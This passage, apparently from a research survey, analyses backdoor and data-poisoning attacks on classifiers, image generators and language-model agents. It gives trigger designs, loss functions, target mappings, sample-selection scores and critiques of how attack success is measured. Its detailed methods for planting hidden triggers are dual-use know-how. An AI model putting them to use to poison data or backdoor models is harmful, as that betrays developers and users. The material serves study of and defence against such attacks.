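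Success and detectability don't always rise together, however. On the 2018 data, values that naturally occur together were more than half as successful as rare values, and the detector found almost none of the poisoned samples. All three strategies worked much better when the attacker poisoned benign programs that resembled malware. Each result comes from three runs, and the runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than 14 percentage points for rare values on the 2018 data.

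Utomo and colleagues changed the numbers in the feature records but did not build the triggers into actual programs. In a real file, the features can depend on one another. For example, adding data to change one value may also change the file's size. So even if an attacker can alter each chosen feature individually, a working program may not be able to have all the trigger values at once.

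## Triggers computed for each input

An input-dependent trigger replaces the fixed pattern δ with a function g that computes a pattern from the picture itself:

τ(x) = x + g(x)

An image of a frog and an image of a ship then receive different changes. In most of these attacks, the function g that computes the trigger is a neural network called the generator, which the attacker trains beforehand or together with a classifier. Researchers developed these triggers largely to test defences designed for fixed triggers.

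Pixel changes alone don't show whether a trigger is fixed. When Chen and colleagues blended a fixed image k into a picture x, the change was α(k − x), which varies with x. A trigger can also vary without depending on the input. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that draws trigger patterns at random from a preset distribution, regardless of the picture.

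Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, call an attack sample-specific if any two different images carry different triggers. This is a weak condition, because minute differences satisfy it even if one image's trigger works perfectly well on all the others. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, set a stricter standard with two conditions:

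- **Diversity.** For any two images x and x′, the ratio ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ stays above some positive constant.
- **Non-reusability.** The model still labels x correctly when x carries the trigger computed for x′.

### Attackers who also run the training

Three of the best-known attacks, WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA, assume that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over, as in *BadNets*. The attacker can therefore choose the loss function as well as the data.

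*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps each picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. For each pixel of the new picture, a warping field M gives the point in the original that supplies its colour. The attacker makes M by choosing random displacements on a coarse grid and interpolating them smoothly over the whole picture. Every picture gets the same M, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the picture and can be much larger at a sharp edge than in a clear sky.

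The attacker doesn't optimise M, only the classifier, whose loss has three terms:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(W(x, M)), t) + L(f(W(x, M′)), y)

Here W applies a warp, and M′ is M with random disturbances. The first term preserves clean accuracy, the second plants the backdoor, and the third teaches the model to ignore other warps. Without the third term, the model scored about as well but learned pixel-level side effects of warping instead of the particular warp.

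WaNet requires its warps to be small, smooth and within the image's edges, but sets no limit on pixel values. With the trigger on about a tenth of the training images, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%. The model correctly labelled 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images with a random warp. When Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph 50 warped images shown on a screen, the ASR was 96%.

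Input-Aware trains a generator and a classifier at the same time. The generator computes a pattern for each picture, and a mask confines the pattern to part of it. The joint loss is

L(f(x), y) + L(f(τ(x)), t) + L(f(x with the trigger for x′), y) + λ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in WaNet. The last, the diversity term, has weight λ and grows when different pictures receive similar patterns. Without it, Nguyen and Tran found that the generator produced the same pattern for every picture. The third term penalises the classifier for responding to a trigger on a picture other than the one it was generated for. This is needed because the patterns could otherwise differ in ways that the classifier ignores. The loss contains no distance or perceptual term, so only the mask limits how visible the trigger is.

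Input-Aware's ASR was above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), with clean accuracy close to that of ordinary models. When triggers were swapped between images, the classifier labelled 95.25%, 88.16% and 96.80% of the images correctly, respectively. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) nonetheless argues that Input-Aware's triggers are often not exclusive to one image. This criticism may be partly right for CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 94.65% on clean images and 88.16% with swapped triggers, but a swapped trigger could have worked on at most 12% of images.

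Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, also train both networks, but with a strict distance bound. They look for classifier parameters θ that

minimise Σ [ αL(f(x; θ), y) + βL(f(τ(x); θ), t) ]

where τ(x) = x + g(x), g is the generator that minimises Σ L(f(τ(x); θ), t), and ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

The weights α and β balance clean accuracy against the backdoor. The generator and classifier depend on each other, so training them is another bilevel problem. The attacker alternates between training the two networks, then freezes the generator and continues to train the classifier. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps. The ASR was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as without an attack.

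WaNet and LIRA were each tested with 40 people who had learned how the attack worked. The participants looked at 25 original and 25 altered traffic signs and decided which were genuine.

| Trigger | Altered images judged genuine | Original images judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 93.9% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 89.9% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 82.6% |
| LIRA | 60.8% | 60.0% |

People couldn't tell LIRA's altered signs from the originals and accepted both equally often. They could often recognise WaNet's altered signs, for example because a round sign was no longer quite round. The figures for the older triggers are identical in both papers, so different people probably judged LIRA's and WaNet's images, but the difference in results is too large for that to matter much.

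### What a jointly trained generator loses

LIRA's generator and classifier adapt to each other over many updates, and the attacker then delivers that same classifier. If the victim trains the model instead, the attacker delivers only poisoned images. The victim starts from different random parameters, perhaps with a different architecture, so the generator has to work on a classifier it wasn't trained with.

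The attacker also loses control of the loss function. The victim minimises the ordinary loss on the data it receives, so the attacker can no longer weight the backdoor against clean accuracy or ensure that the model trains on each image both with and without its trigger. LIRA uses every training image in both forms, so a poisoning rate has no clear meaning for it, and its 100% ASR can't be compared with that of an attacker who alters 1% of somebody else's data.

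Control of training probably also explains how LIRA can use such faint triggers. Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when they bounded the trigger's size at values between 0.001 and 0.1. An attacker who controls only the data has less freedom to make the trigger faint. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) notes that a model barely learns the backdoor if the trigger is too slight, as Lin and colleagues found with a faint sinusoid.

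### Attackers who only supply data

One way to avoid the problem is to design the generator without reference to any classifier. The attack of Li, Li and colleagues, known as ISSBA, borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder hides a short string in an image, and a decoder tries to read it back. The attacker trains the two networks together on clean images to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

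- the L2 size of the change to the image;
- LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images through the features of a pretrained network;
- a critic loss, from a network that judges how natural the encoded image looks;
- the decoder's error in recovering the string.

The encoder hides the same string differently in each image, and its output is the triggered image. The attacker gives these images the target label, and the victim's model learns to associate the hidden string with that label.

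With 10% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An encoder trained on one of these datasets also worked on the other, with an ASR of at least 99.4%, so the attacker doesn't need to train it on the same kind of images as the victim's.

ISSBA's triggers can still work when moved to other images, especially faces. Swapping triggers between images reduced the ASR from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the celebrity faces. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are so similar that a trigger made for one also works on another. The attack meets their definition on both datasets but would fail Nguyen and Tran's stricter definition on faces.

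The term "invisible" also needs qualifying, because the four terms penalise large changes but don't cap them. On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value was about 83 out of 255, compared with 23 for the blended image. Li and colleagues argue that their images still look natural, while the blended pattern is visible on dark backgrounds. This is plausible because pixel norms are a poor measure of visibility, but it rests on their own inspection of the images.

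A trigger that varies by input may also need more poisoned data than a simple one. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, retested ISSBA on CIFAR-10 and found an attack success rate of 98.1% when 5% of the data were poisoned, 84.1% at 1% and 48.3% at 0.5%. The rate for a fixed patch stayed at about 100% at all three poisoning levels.

Clean-label attackers can also use generators. Luo and colleagues train a generator against a classifier trained on clean data. For target-class images, their loss pushes the classifier's prediction towards the least likely class, much as Turner and colleagues made images harder to recognise. A second loss term applies to images from other classes, and LPIPS and an L∞ cap limit how much each image changes.

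Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, instead train the generator against a surrogate f that imitates the victim's poisoned model, which doesn't exist until the generator has produced the poison. The attacker alternates between two steps. The surrogate learns from clean images and triggered target-class images, all correctly labelled, as the victim's model will. The generator then learns to minimise, over images of all classes,

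Σ [ L(f(τ(x)), t) + λ₂‖τ(x) − x‖² + λ_d L(h(τ(x)), y) ]

The first term favors triggers that succeed against the surrogate. The second keeps the trigger small, and is simplified here; the original measures only the noise that the generator adds. The third encourages h, a classifier trained without poison, to still give the triggered image its correct label y. Without this term, the generator tended to produce adversarial examples, which mislead even unpoisoned models.

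The noise had an L∞ limit of 10/255, but the attack also blurs the picture slightly, so the total change can be larger. The ASR was 97.73% on CIFAR-10, 99.84% on celebrity faces in eight classes and 83.78% on ten ImageNet classes. The best older clean-label attack in the same comparison, Barni and colleagues' sinusoid, reached 69.35% on CIFAR-10. All of these attacks altered 5% of the training data, or half of the target class.

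Alternating the two steps helped most with small triggers, where it gave a higher ASR than training the generator without alternation. But these tests used a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model, so they don't show how a mismatch would affect the ASR. Sleeper Agent, which also relies on a surrogate, lost most of its success when the architectures differed.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Labels of poisoned images | Limit on the trigger | Main result |
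|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Data and training | Changed | Small, smooth warp | 99.55%, CIFAR-10 |
| Input-Aware | Data and training | Changed | Mask only | 99.32%, CIFAR-10 |
| LIRA | Data and training | Changed | L∞ ≤ 0.005 | 100%, CIFAR-10 |
| ISSBA | Data | Changed | Perceptual penalties, no cap | 99.5%, 200 ImageNet classes |
| COMBAT | Data | Correct | L∞ ≤ 10/255, before blurring | 97.73%, CIFAR-10 |

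Only the last two rows show the effect of poisoned data on a model that someone else trains, and they differ in dataset, labels and poisoning rate. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) extends the first group's joint approach to generators that also take a target label as input.

### Close in pixels, far apart in features

A distance bound keeps the triggered image close to the original in its pixel values, but not necessarily in the model's features. Suppose one feature is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, where each weight is 1 or −1. Changing every value by 4/255 in the direction given by the sign of its weight moves the feature by about 48, while choosing each direction at random typically moves it by less than 1.

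The final layer receives only features, so an attack that changes the label must also change the features, even when a tight bound keeps the input nearly the same. Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack deliberately exploits this gap between input similarity and feature similarity.

Doan and colleagues infer that LIRA's small perturbation makes only a minimal difference to the features, because heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier looked almost the same for clean and triggered images. But heat maps show which parts of an image the classifier relied on, and don't measure how much its features changed. *DEFEAT* (2022), by contrast, criticises attacks that make the trigger invisible in the image but ignore its abnormal features, and *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* notes that backdoors tend to leave detectable traces in the features. The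 latter paper's attack adds a separate loss term to bring the features of clean and triggered images together, which would be unnecessary if a small pixel change did so automatically.

### Where triggered images lie

The Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA), by Wang, Li and Wong, judges a triggered image by how common similar clean images are, instead of by its distance from the original. A triggered image can be very close to its original and still lie in a region where clean images almost never occur. The attacker supplies only data, gives the poisoned images the target label and keeps each pixel change within 4/255.

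Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, meaning how common such images are, and q(x) the density of triggered ones. Their ratio is r(x) = p(x)/q(x). If ρ is the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training images around x is

s(x) = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)r(x))

Wang, Li and Wong assume that the victim's model is ideal, in the sense that it outputs the true probability of each label in the poisoned data. If a clean model gives the target label a probability of c(x), the poisoned model gives it c(x) + (1 − c(x))s(x). The attacker therefore wants two averages to be small:

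L₁ = average over clean images of (1 − c(x))s(x)

L₂ = average over triggered images of (1 − c(x))(1 − s(x))

L₁ is the damage to clean predictions, and L₂ is the backdoor's failure rate. Both shrink when clean and triggered images hardly overlap. With 1% of the data poisoned, an image equally common in both groups has s = 0.01, so the poison barely affects its label. An image 1,000 times as common among triggered images as among clean ones has s = 0.91.

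Nobody knows r(x) for real images, so a second network estimates it. The estimate goes out of date whenever the generator changes, so the attacker has to alternate between updating the generator and updating the second network. The full objective also has a small third term, the loss of a clean classifier on triggered images labeled t, which stabilizes the optimization.

This derivation supports the claim that keeping a trigger within a pixel bound is different from placing the triggered image among ordinary images. It provides less evidence about features than the paper suggests, because Wang, Li and Wong discuss where triggered samples lie in the model's feature space but estimate the ratio from the images themselves and measure no distance between features. The theory also can't explain why one trigger should be better than another that never appears in ordinary images. A bright corner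 patch that appears in no clean picture already has a ratio near zero, so it is almost ideal by this standard.

### High scores that do not last

The paper's experiments are more informative about whether a backdoor persists. Wang, Li and Wong compared DSA with six other data-poisoning attacks, including the patch, the blended image and ISSBA, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. With 5% of the data poisoned, every attack had an ASR above 93% on every dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of clean images, a common way to try to remove a backdoor. After the strongest of three fine-tuning methods, none of the other six attacks had an ASR above 14%, and most fell below 5%. LIRA, which they report separately because it has no poisoning rate, dropped from 95% to under 10% on CIFAR-10.

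An ASR near 100% straight after training is therefore weak evidence of how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. DSA's own results on CIFAR-10 also show this. When Wang, Li and Wong varied the clean classifier they used to design the trigger, the initial ASR stayed between 99.2% and 99.7%, but after one kind of fine-tuning it ranged from 13% to 79%.

After the strongest fine-tuning, the model still assigned between 31% and 100% of DSA's triggered images to the target class, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate. DSA beat the next-best attack by about 30 to 100 percentage points, a wider range than the 50 to 85 in the paper's abstract. On GTSRB, ISSBA survived the two weaker fine-tuning methods better than DSA in several tests, but the strongest method almost eliminated ISSBA. A defence that cleans suspicious samples before training cut DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 17%.

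It is also unclear how much of the attack success that survived fine-tuning came from a backdoor. DSA's third loss term rewards triggers that mislead a clean classifier, an effect that Huynh and colleagues added a term to prevent. Fine-tuning can't remove a weakness that ordinary models share. The ASR of a model trained without poison would separate that weakness from the backdoor, but the main comparison doesn't include such a model.

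## How triggers are mapped to target labels

Most backdoor attacks send every triggered input to the same label. An attacker can also make the output depend on the input's own class, or on which of several triggers it carries. For a classifier with the classes bird, frog and truck, the table shows the label the attacker wants for a triggered picture of each class under four mappings.

| Mapping | Triggered bird | Triggered frog | Triggered truck |
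|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to one label | bird | bird | bird |
| One source class (frog) to one label | bird | bird | truck |
| Each class to the next | frog | truck | bird |
| Several triggers: trigger A | bird | bird | bird |
| Several triggers: trigger B | frog | frog | frog |
| Several triggers: trigger C | truck | truck | truck |

In the first mapping, called all-to-one, the model only has to detect the trigger. In the second, it must also recognise a frog, because a truck with the trigger should still be classified as a truck. The one-source clean-label attacks of Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues don't require the trigger to fail on other classes.

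The third mapping is called all-to-all. If the classes have numbers from 0 to K − 1, its usual form is

η(y) = (y + 1) mod K

where η(y) is the label the attacker wants for a triggered input of class y. The model has to recognise every class despite the trigger, then give a different answer from its usual one. This mapping needs false labels. If the attacker put the trigger equally often on correctly labelled pictures of every class, it would carry no information about the label.

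Doan, Lao and Li point out in *Marksman Backdoor* that an all-to-all attacker can still get only one predetermined label from a given picture. Only the fourth mapping lets the attacker choose the label at test time. The model can again ignore the picture's content, but it has to distinguish the triggers. This is harder than the case defined in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026), where several triggers lead to the same label, so the model can treat them alike.

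### What extra targets cost

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, measured how much harder a single trigger is to learn when it has several targets. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into groups and gave each group its own target label. They then added a small white patch to 100 training images (0.2% of the data) and gave those images false labels. The attack success rate was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

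This drop may come partly from having fewer poisoned images per target, since a single target gets all 100 images while each of ten targets gets about ten. The need to recognise the source class probably matters too. Patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the blended patterns obscuring the features that identify the class. Early in training, the loss on poisoned images fell rapidly only with a single target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean images.

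Earlier attacks sent each class to the next or chose targets at random. Wang and colleagues instead train a surrogate model, average its features over each class, and use the distance d(i, j) between two averages to measure how different classes i and j are. They put similar classes in the same group, then choose the groups' targets to maximise

Σ d(j, target of j's group), summed over all classes j.

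An attacker might group similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and assign them one target label, such as "truck". The model can separate such a group from the other classes with a simpler boundary, and the group's features overlap less with those of a distant target. This grouping probably also helps because a model that mistakes a triggered cat image for a dog still outputs the target label.

With five targets and the same 100 images, the new mapping raised the attack success rate from 50.7% to 73.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the rate by an average of 25.8 percentage points with 10 targets, but only 5.7 with 100, because every class then has its own target and there is nothing to group. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

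Most of the benefit seems to come from how the classes are grouped. In a test with 20 targets on CIFAR-100, grouping the classes at random lowered the result by 23.84 points, while assigning targets to the groups at random lowered it by 0.83. The evidence for choosing distant targets is weaker, although choosing targets at random lowered the result by 7.09 points when there were 100 targets. Across random all-to-all mappings on CIFAR-10, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.416, which Wang and colleagues describe as not statistically significant.

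### A generator that takes the wanted label

The obvious way to let an attacker choose any label at test time is to plant a separate trigger for each one. Two earlier attacks varied the strength of one pattern or put patterns in different colour channels, but they could handle only three or four labels. Doan, Lao and Li replace the separate patterns with a single generator g, which takes both the wanted label c and the image x:

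τ(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for classifier parameters θ that minimise

Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + α Σ L(f(τ(c, x); θ), c)

where the second sum uses wanted labels c that differ from the correct label y. The generator in this formula is itself the solution to another problem, as in LIRA. It minimises

Σ [ L(f(τ(c, x); θ), c) − β‖g(c, x)‖₂ ]

The weight α balances the backdoor against clean accuracy. The term with β rewards a larger L2 norm, whereas many attacks penalise one. Since the L∞ bound still limits the change to each pixel, this term favours patterns that spread over the whole image instead of changing a few places. Doan, Lao and Li set ε to 0.05. They update the classifier at every step but the generator only about once per pass through the data, which they found made training more stable.

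For comparison, they planted a different patch for each label. After poisoning 10% of the training data, they tested every image with every wrong label as the target.

| Dataset | ASR, separate patches | ASR, Marksman |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 37.6% | 99.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The patches failed almost completely on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model would have to learn 200 of them. Poisoning half of the data raised their ASR to at least 95% on every dataset but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, while Marksman never lowered it by more than one point.

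This comparison assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process and delivers the finished model. Doan, Lao and Li also tested a weaker attacker by freezing the trained generator and using it to poison the data for a new classifier. The attack success rate was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, even when the new classifier had a different architecture.

That is surprisingly high for a generator that adapted to another classifier during training. They conjecture that the generator learns to approximate adversarial examples, which can transfer between models. Like the main DSA comparison, this test has no unpoisoned classifier as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the poisoned data.

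### Triggers that share parts

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) addresses the same goal for an attacker who can alter only training images and their labels. The attacker sees the labelled dataset and can use a public pretrained model as a surrogate, but has no access to the victim's model or training. Ordinary attacks of this kind need hundreds of poisoned images for one target class. Repeating them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require poisoning over 10% of the data.

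Schneider and colleagues reduce this number by giving similar classes similar triggers. They run sample images of each class through the surrogate and compress the resulting features into a short list of numbers that separate the classes well. For each number, a class gets a 1 if its average is above the average for all classes and a 0 otherwise. They then draw this code as a grid of black and white squares, which is the class's trigger.

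Suppose one square happened to be white for most animals and black for most vehicles. Every poisoned image labelled as an animal or a vehicle would then help the model learn to link that square's colour to those groups. With shared parts like this, the model can learn a small set of them instead of 1,000 unrelated patterns. The comparison below uses random coloured grids, one per class, as the unrelated patterns.

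| Poisoned images, ImageNet | Share of data | ASR, shared parts | ASR, unrelated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

With 2,000 poisoned images, each class has only two. Sharing parts between classes helps greatly at this level but hurts slightly at 8,000, because the codes are too short to distinguish every class. The jump in the last column occurs because the model learns the unrelated patterns either thoroughly or hardly at all. In the runs that Schneider and colleagues tracked, the model learned these patterns only after it had begun to overfit the training data, so stopping training earlier would have prevented the backdoor. It learned the shared parts gradually, alongside the ordinary task.

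The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the form of the trigger. When Schneider and colleagues blended the same codes over the whole image instead of stamping them in a corner, the ASR was only 0.4% with 2,000 poisoned images and 92.9% with 8,000.

They then fixed the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and increased the number of classes. The ASR was 99.73% for 2,000 classes, 91.75% for 4,000 and 47.31% for 6,000. The paper's abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, but more than half of the attempts failed at that size. The unrelated patterns did slightly better with 2,000 classes, at 99.98%, but almost never worked with 4,000 or 6,000.

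Schneider and colleagues tested whether poison in one class helps the attack on another. They put one poisoned image in each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number grew, the ASR for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image. With unrelated patterns, adding poison to the other classes had no such effect. A developer who carefully checks the images of one important class may therefore still leave it exposed.

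These results apply to visible triggers and models trained from scratch. They also depend on a surrogate model about as accurate as the victim's.

### Some labels are harder targets

Papers often test a single target class, usually the first in the dataset, but the result can depend heavily on this choice. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang and colleagues tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target of a dirty-label patch attack with 20 poisoned images. When they chose the images at random, the ASR was 81.22% for the first class, airplane, but about 45% for frog. Choosing images by a pointwise score raised the ASR for frog to about 70%. Their selector, which picks images that together represent the candidate pool, reached about 89% for frog and roughly 95% to 99% for each of the other nine targets.

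A comparison with only airplane as the target class would have understated how much the selection method can matter. Changing the target also changes which images can be poisoned, because a dirty-label attacker draws them from all the other classes. The low figure for frog could therefore come from the frog class itself, the images available to poison, or both.

The *Checkerboard* attack's results varied less between targets. Yang and colleagues tested every class as the target in the two datasets with fewer classes, and the first ten classes in the other two.

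| Dataset | First class | Average over targets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.72% | 93.04% | 90.35% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.39% | 97.60% | 95.65% | 99.98% |
| CelebA-8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 83.76% | 82.92% | 79.25% | 87.63% |

The paper's main results use the first class, which is a slightly better target than average on CIFAR-10 and IN-100 and a slightly worse one on CIFAR-100. Frog reached 90.59% in this attack, slightly above automobile, which was the lowest of the ten classes. How hard a class is to target evidently depends on the attack as well as the class.

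An average over targets can also hide near-total failure on some of them. One comparison in *Marksman Backdoor* used a different reflection image as the trigger for each MNIST target digit. The average ASR was 34.1%, but the rates for individual digits ranged from 0.6% to 95.4%. Because the trigger changed along with the target, either could explain the spread.

### When the output is not a label

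A classifier attack succeeds if the output equals t. For a model that produces text, actions or images, the attacker needs a set A of outputs that count as success, and the aim becomes to maximise

Pr[ output for τ(x) is in A ]

These models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the probability covers repeated runs on the same input as well as different inputs. A larger A also makes the target easier to reach. For example, it is easier to make a model answer in German than to make it produce one exact German sentence.

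For text models, the target is often a property of the answer, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues tried to produce or the German that Clarke and colleagues tested for. Vision-language models answer in free text about images and have no fixed list of categories, so *MTAttack* (2025) ties each trigger to a concept. Planting several triggers at once is difficult because they interfere with one another.

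For an agent, A can be a particular action, such as the hidden tool call that Pallakonda and colleagues studied. The measured success rate then depends on how many attempts the test allows. Hu and colleagues' test required only one success in 32 attempts. A model that issued the command 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass that test on about 28% of prompts (1 − 0.99³²).

Image generators need a measure of closeness, because a generated picture will almost never match the target exactly. In *TooBad*, the target is one fixed picture x*, such as a hat. The attacker chooses the trigger δ, which goes into the diffusion model's starting noise ε, to minimise the average of

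‖a(t)x* + b(t)ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

The first two terms give the target picture with the usual amount of noise for step t, where a(t) and b(t) set the proportions of picture and noise. M(ε + δ, t) is what an unpoisoned model has produced from the triggered noise by that step. A good trigger therefore moves the clean model's output towards the target before any poisoning, so the poisoned training has less to change. The attacker then fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so this attack assumes control of training as well as data.

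The study measures success in three ways. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of generated pictures close enough to the target to count as a match. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between pixel values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the pictures' structure. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning data poisoned, TooBad had an ASR of 93%, while VillanDiffusion, an older attack with a hand-picked trigger, had 0%.

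Closeness scores can be misleading without the match rate. When the older attacks failed, their models produced black pictures with stray marks, but these had the low MSE and high SSIM expected of a successful attack, so the study discarded those scores. The measures can also disagree when attacks succeed. With 10% of the data poisoned, TooBad had a higher ASR than VillanDiffusion (99% against 96%), but VillanDiffusion had a better SSIM (0.986 against 0.961).

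Image generation also has no direct equivalent of clean accuracy. *TooBad* instead uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the pictures generated without a trigger differ, as a group, from real ones. FID therefore measures overall output quality rather than whether each output is correct.

The choice of target picture made a modest difference at a 1% poisoning rate, where the ASR was 93% for the hat, 87% for a cat and 86% for a stop sign. At 5%, all three reached 98% or 99%. But three harmless pictures are a small sample, and the attacker computes a new trigger for each one.

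Other attacks on image generators change only part of the picture. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, separates attacks that produce a fixed target image from those that replace one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, and those that insert a small patch into the picture. Each kind needs its own measures, so most scores are comparable only within one kind. Some generators also accept triggers in both the text prompt and an input image. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only the overall ASR with both triggers present, because that figure doesn't show how much each trigger contributes.

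## Scoring samples one by one

The attacker has to design the trigger, choose its target label, and decide which samples will carry it. Most attacks pick the samples at random, but Muhamed and colleagues got success rates from 3% to 80% with poison sets of the same size, which suggests that some samples help the attack more than others.

An attacker can choose better samples by giving each candidate a pointwise score, which estimates how much that sample would help the attack by itself, and then poisoning the highest-scoring ones. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which differ in what they measure, how much computation they need and which kind of sample they favour.

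### Samples that the model forgets

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, took their score from research on ordinary training, which had found that hard or easily forgotten examples matter most for the boundary between classes. They count forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model gives a poisoned sample the target label after one pass through the training data but a different label after the next. Over E passes, the count for a sample x is

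F(x) = the number of passes s, from 1 to E − 1, with f(τ(x); θₛ) = t and f(τ(x); θₛ₊₁) ≠ t

where θₛ stands for the parameters after pass s. Suppose the attacker has put the trigger on three frog pictures and labelled them "bird".

| Picture | Model's output after passes 1 to 6 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|
| A | frog, bird, bird, bird, bird, bird | 0 |
| B | frog, bird, frog, bird, bird, bird | 1 |
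| C | bird, frog, bird, frog, frog, bird | 2 |

The attacker would keep picture C and drop picture A. Oddly, a picture the model never learns to call a bird also scores zero.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice. Li, Xia and colleagues extended this work in 2023 and found that a slightly smaller network never forgot roughly 62% of its poisoned samples.

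To check whether the forgotten samples matter more, Xia and colleagues removed part of the poison set and measured how well the attack still worked. Random removal weakened the attack from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten samples first, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed until 40% were gone. It fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, then dropped quickly once they began removing samples the model had forgotten. In the extended study, removing up to about 60% in this order barely affected the attack, while removing the most-forgotten samples first weakened it most.

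The modest fall between 40% and 60% shows a limit of the score. All the samples removed by then had a count of zero, which marks them as equally useless, but removing the last of them did some harm.

### Why one pass is not enough

The simplest way to use the count is to run a trial attack with more samples than the budget allows and keep the ones the model forgets most often. But a trial with 1,000 poisoned samples covers only 2% of CIFAR-10's training images, and the best candidates are probably among the rest.

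Poisoning more samples in the trial doesn't solve this. When Xia and colleagues did so, the number of samples the model never forgot kept rising, while the number it forgot more than once stayed about the same. They think the trigger is so easy to learn that, with plenty of examples, the model learns it before differences between the samples can emerge.

Their solution, the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), keeps the trial small and repeats it. The attacker starts with a random pool of the same size as the final poison set, trains a surrogate model on it together with the clean data, and counts each sample's forgetting events. The attacker then replaces the least-forgotten samples with new random ones, trains another surrogate from scratch and counts again. A single round amounts to the simple method above. In the experiments, the ASR rose with more rounds, but more slowly after about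 ten.

Even this search covers only part of the data. If the pool holds 500 samples and the attacker replaces half of them in each of ten rounds, the search draws at most 3,000 of the 50,000 images. The last 250 also enter the poison set without being scored. Li, Xia and colleagues tried replacing fewer samples in later rounds, which leaves fewer unscored at the end, but this raised the average ASR only from 91.6% to 92.3%. Using the finished model's confidence in the target label instead of forgetting events lowered the average to 91.0%, while random choice gave 87.1%.

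FUS matched the ASR of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned samples, on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes. These figures are for an attacker whose surrogate model has the same architecture and training settings as the victim model. When the two models differed, FUS needed 41% to 91% as many samples as random selection.

Selection raised ASR by only two to five percentage points in the matched setting. The savings in samples are larger because ASR rises slowly once it is high. In Xia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, random selection (replacing the whole pool every round) reached an ASR of 87.6% with 500 samples and 93.2% with 750. Replacing half the pool each round reached 92.1% with 500.

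### Scoring during training

FUS trains a new model in every round, which makes it slow. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, kept the repeated filtering but replaced the count with a score that is available after a few passes through the data:

RD(x) = ‖f(τ(x); θ) − e(t)‖₂

Here f gives the model's probability for every class, and e(t) is the ideal output, with probability 1 for the target label and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are bird, frog and truck, and the target is "bird". If the model's output for a triggered picture is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), its distance from e(t) is √(0.9² + 0.7² + 0.2²), or about 1.16. For an output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the distance is about 0.12.

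The score roughly approximates the size of the loss gradient, or how strongly the sample changes the model in training. Wu and colleagues reason that a sample far from the target class shifts the model's decision boundary more, which leaves a larger region where the backdoor works.

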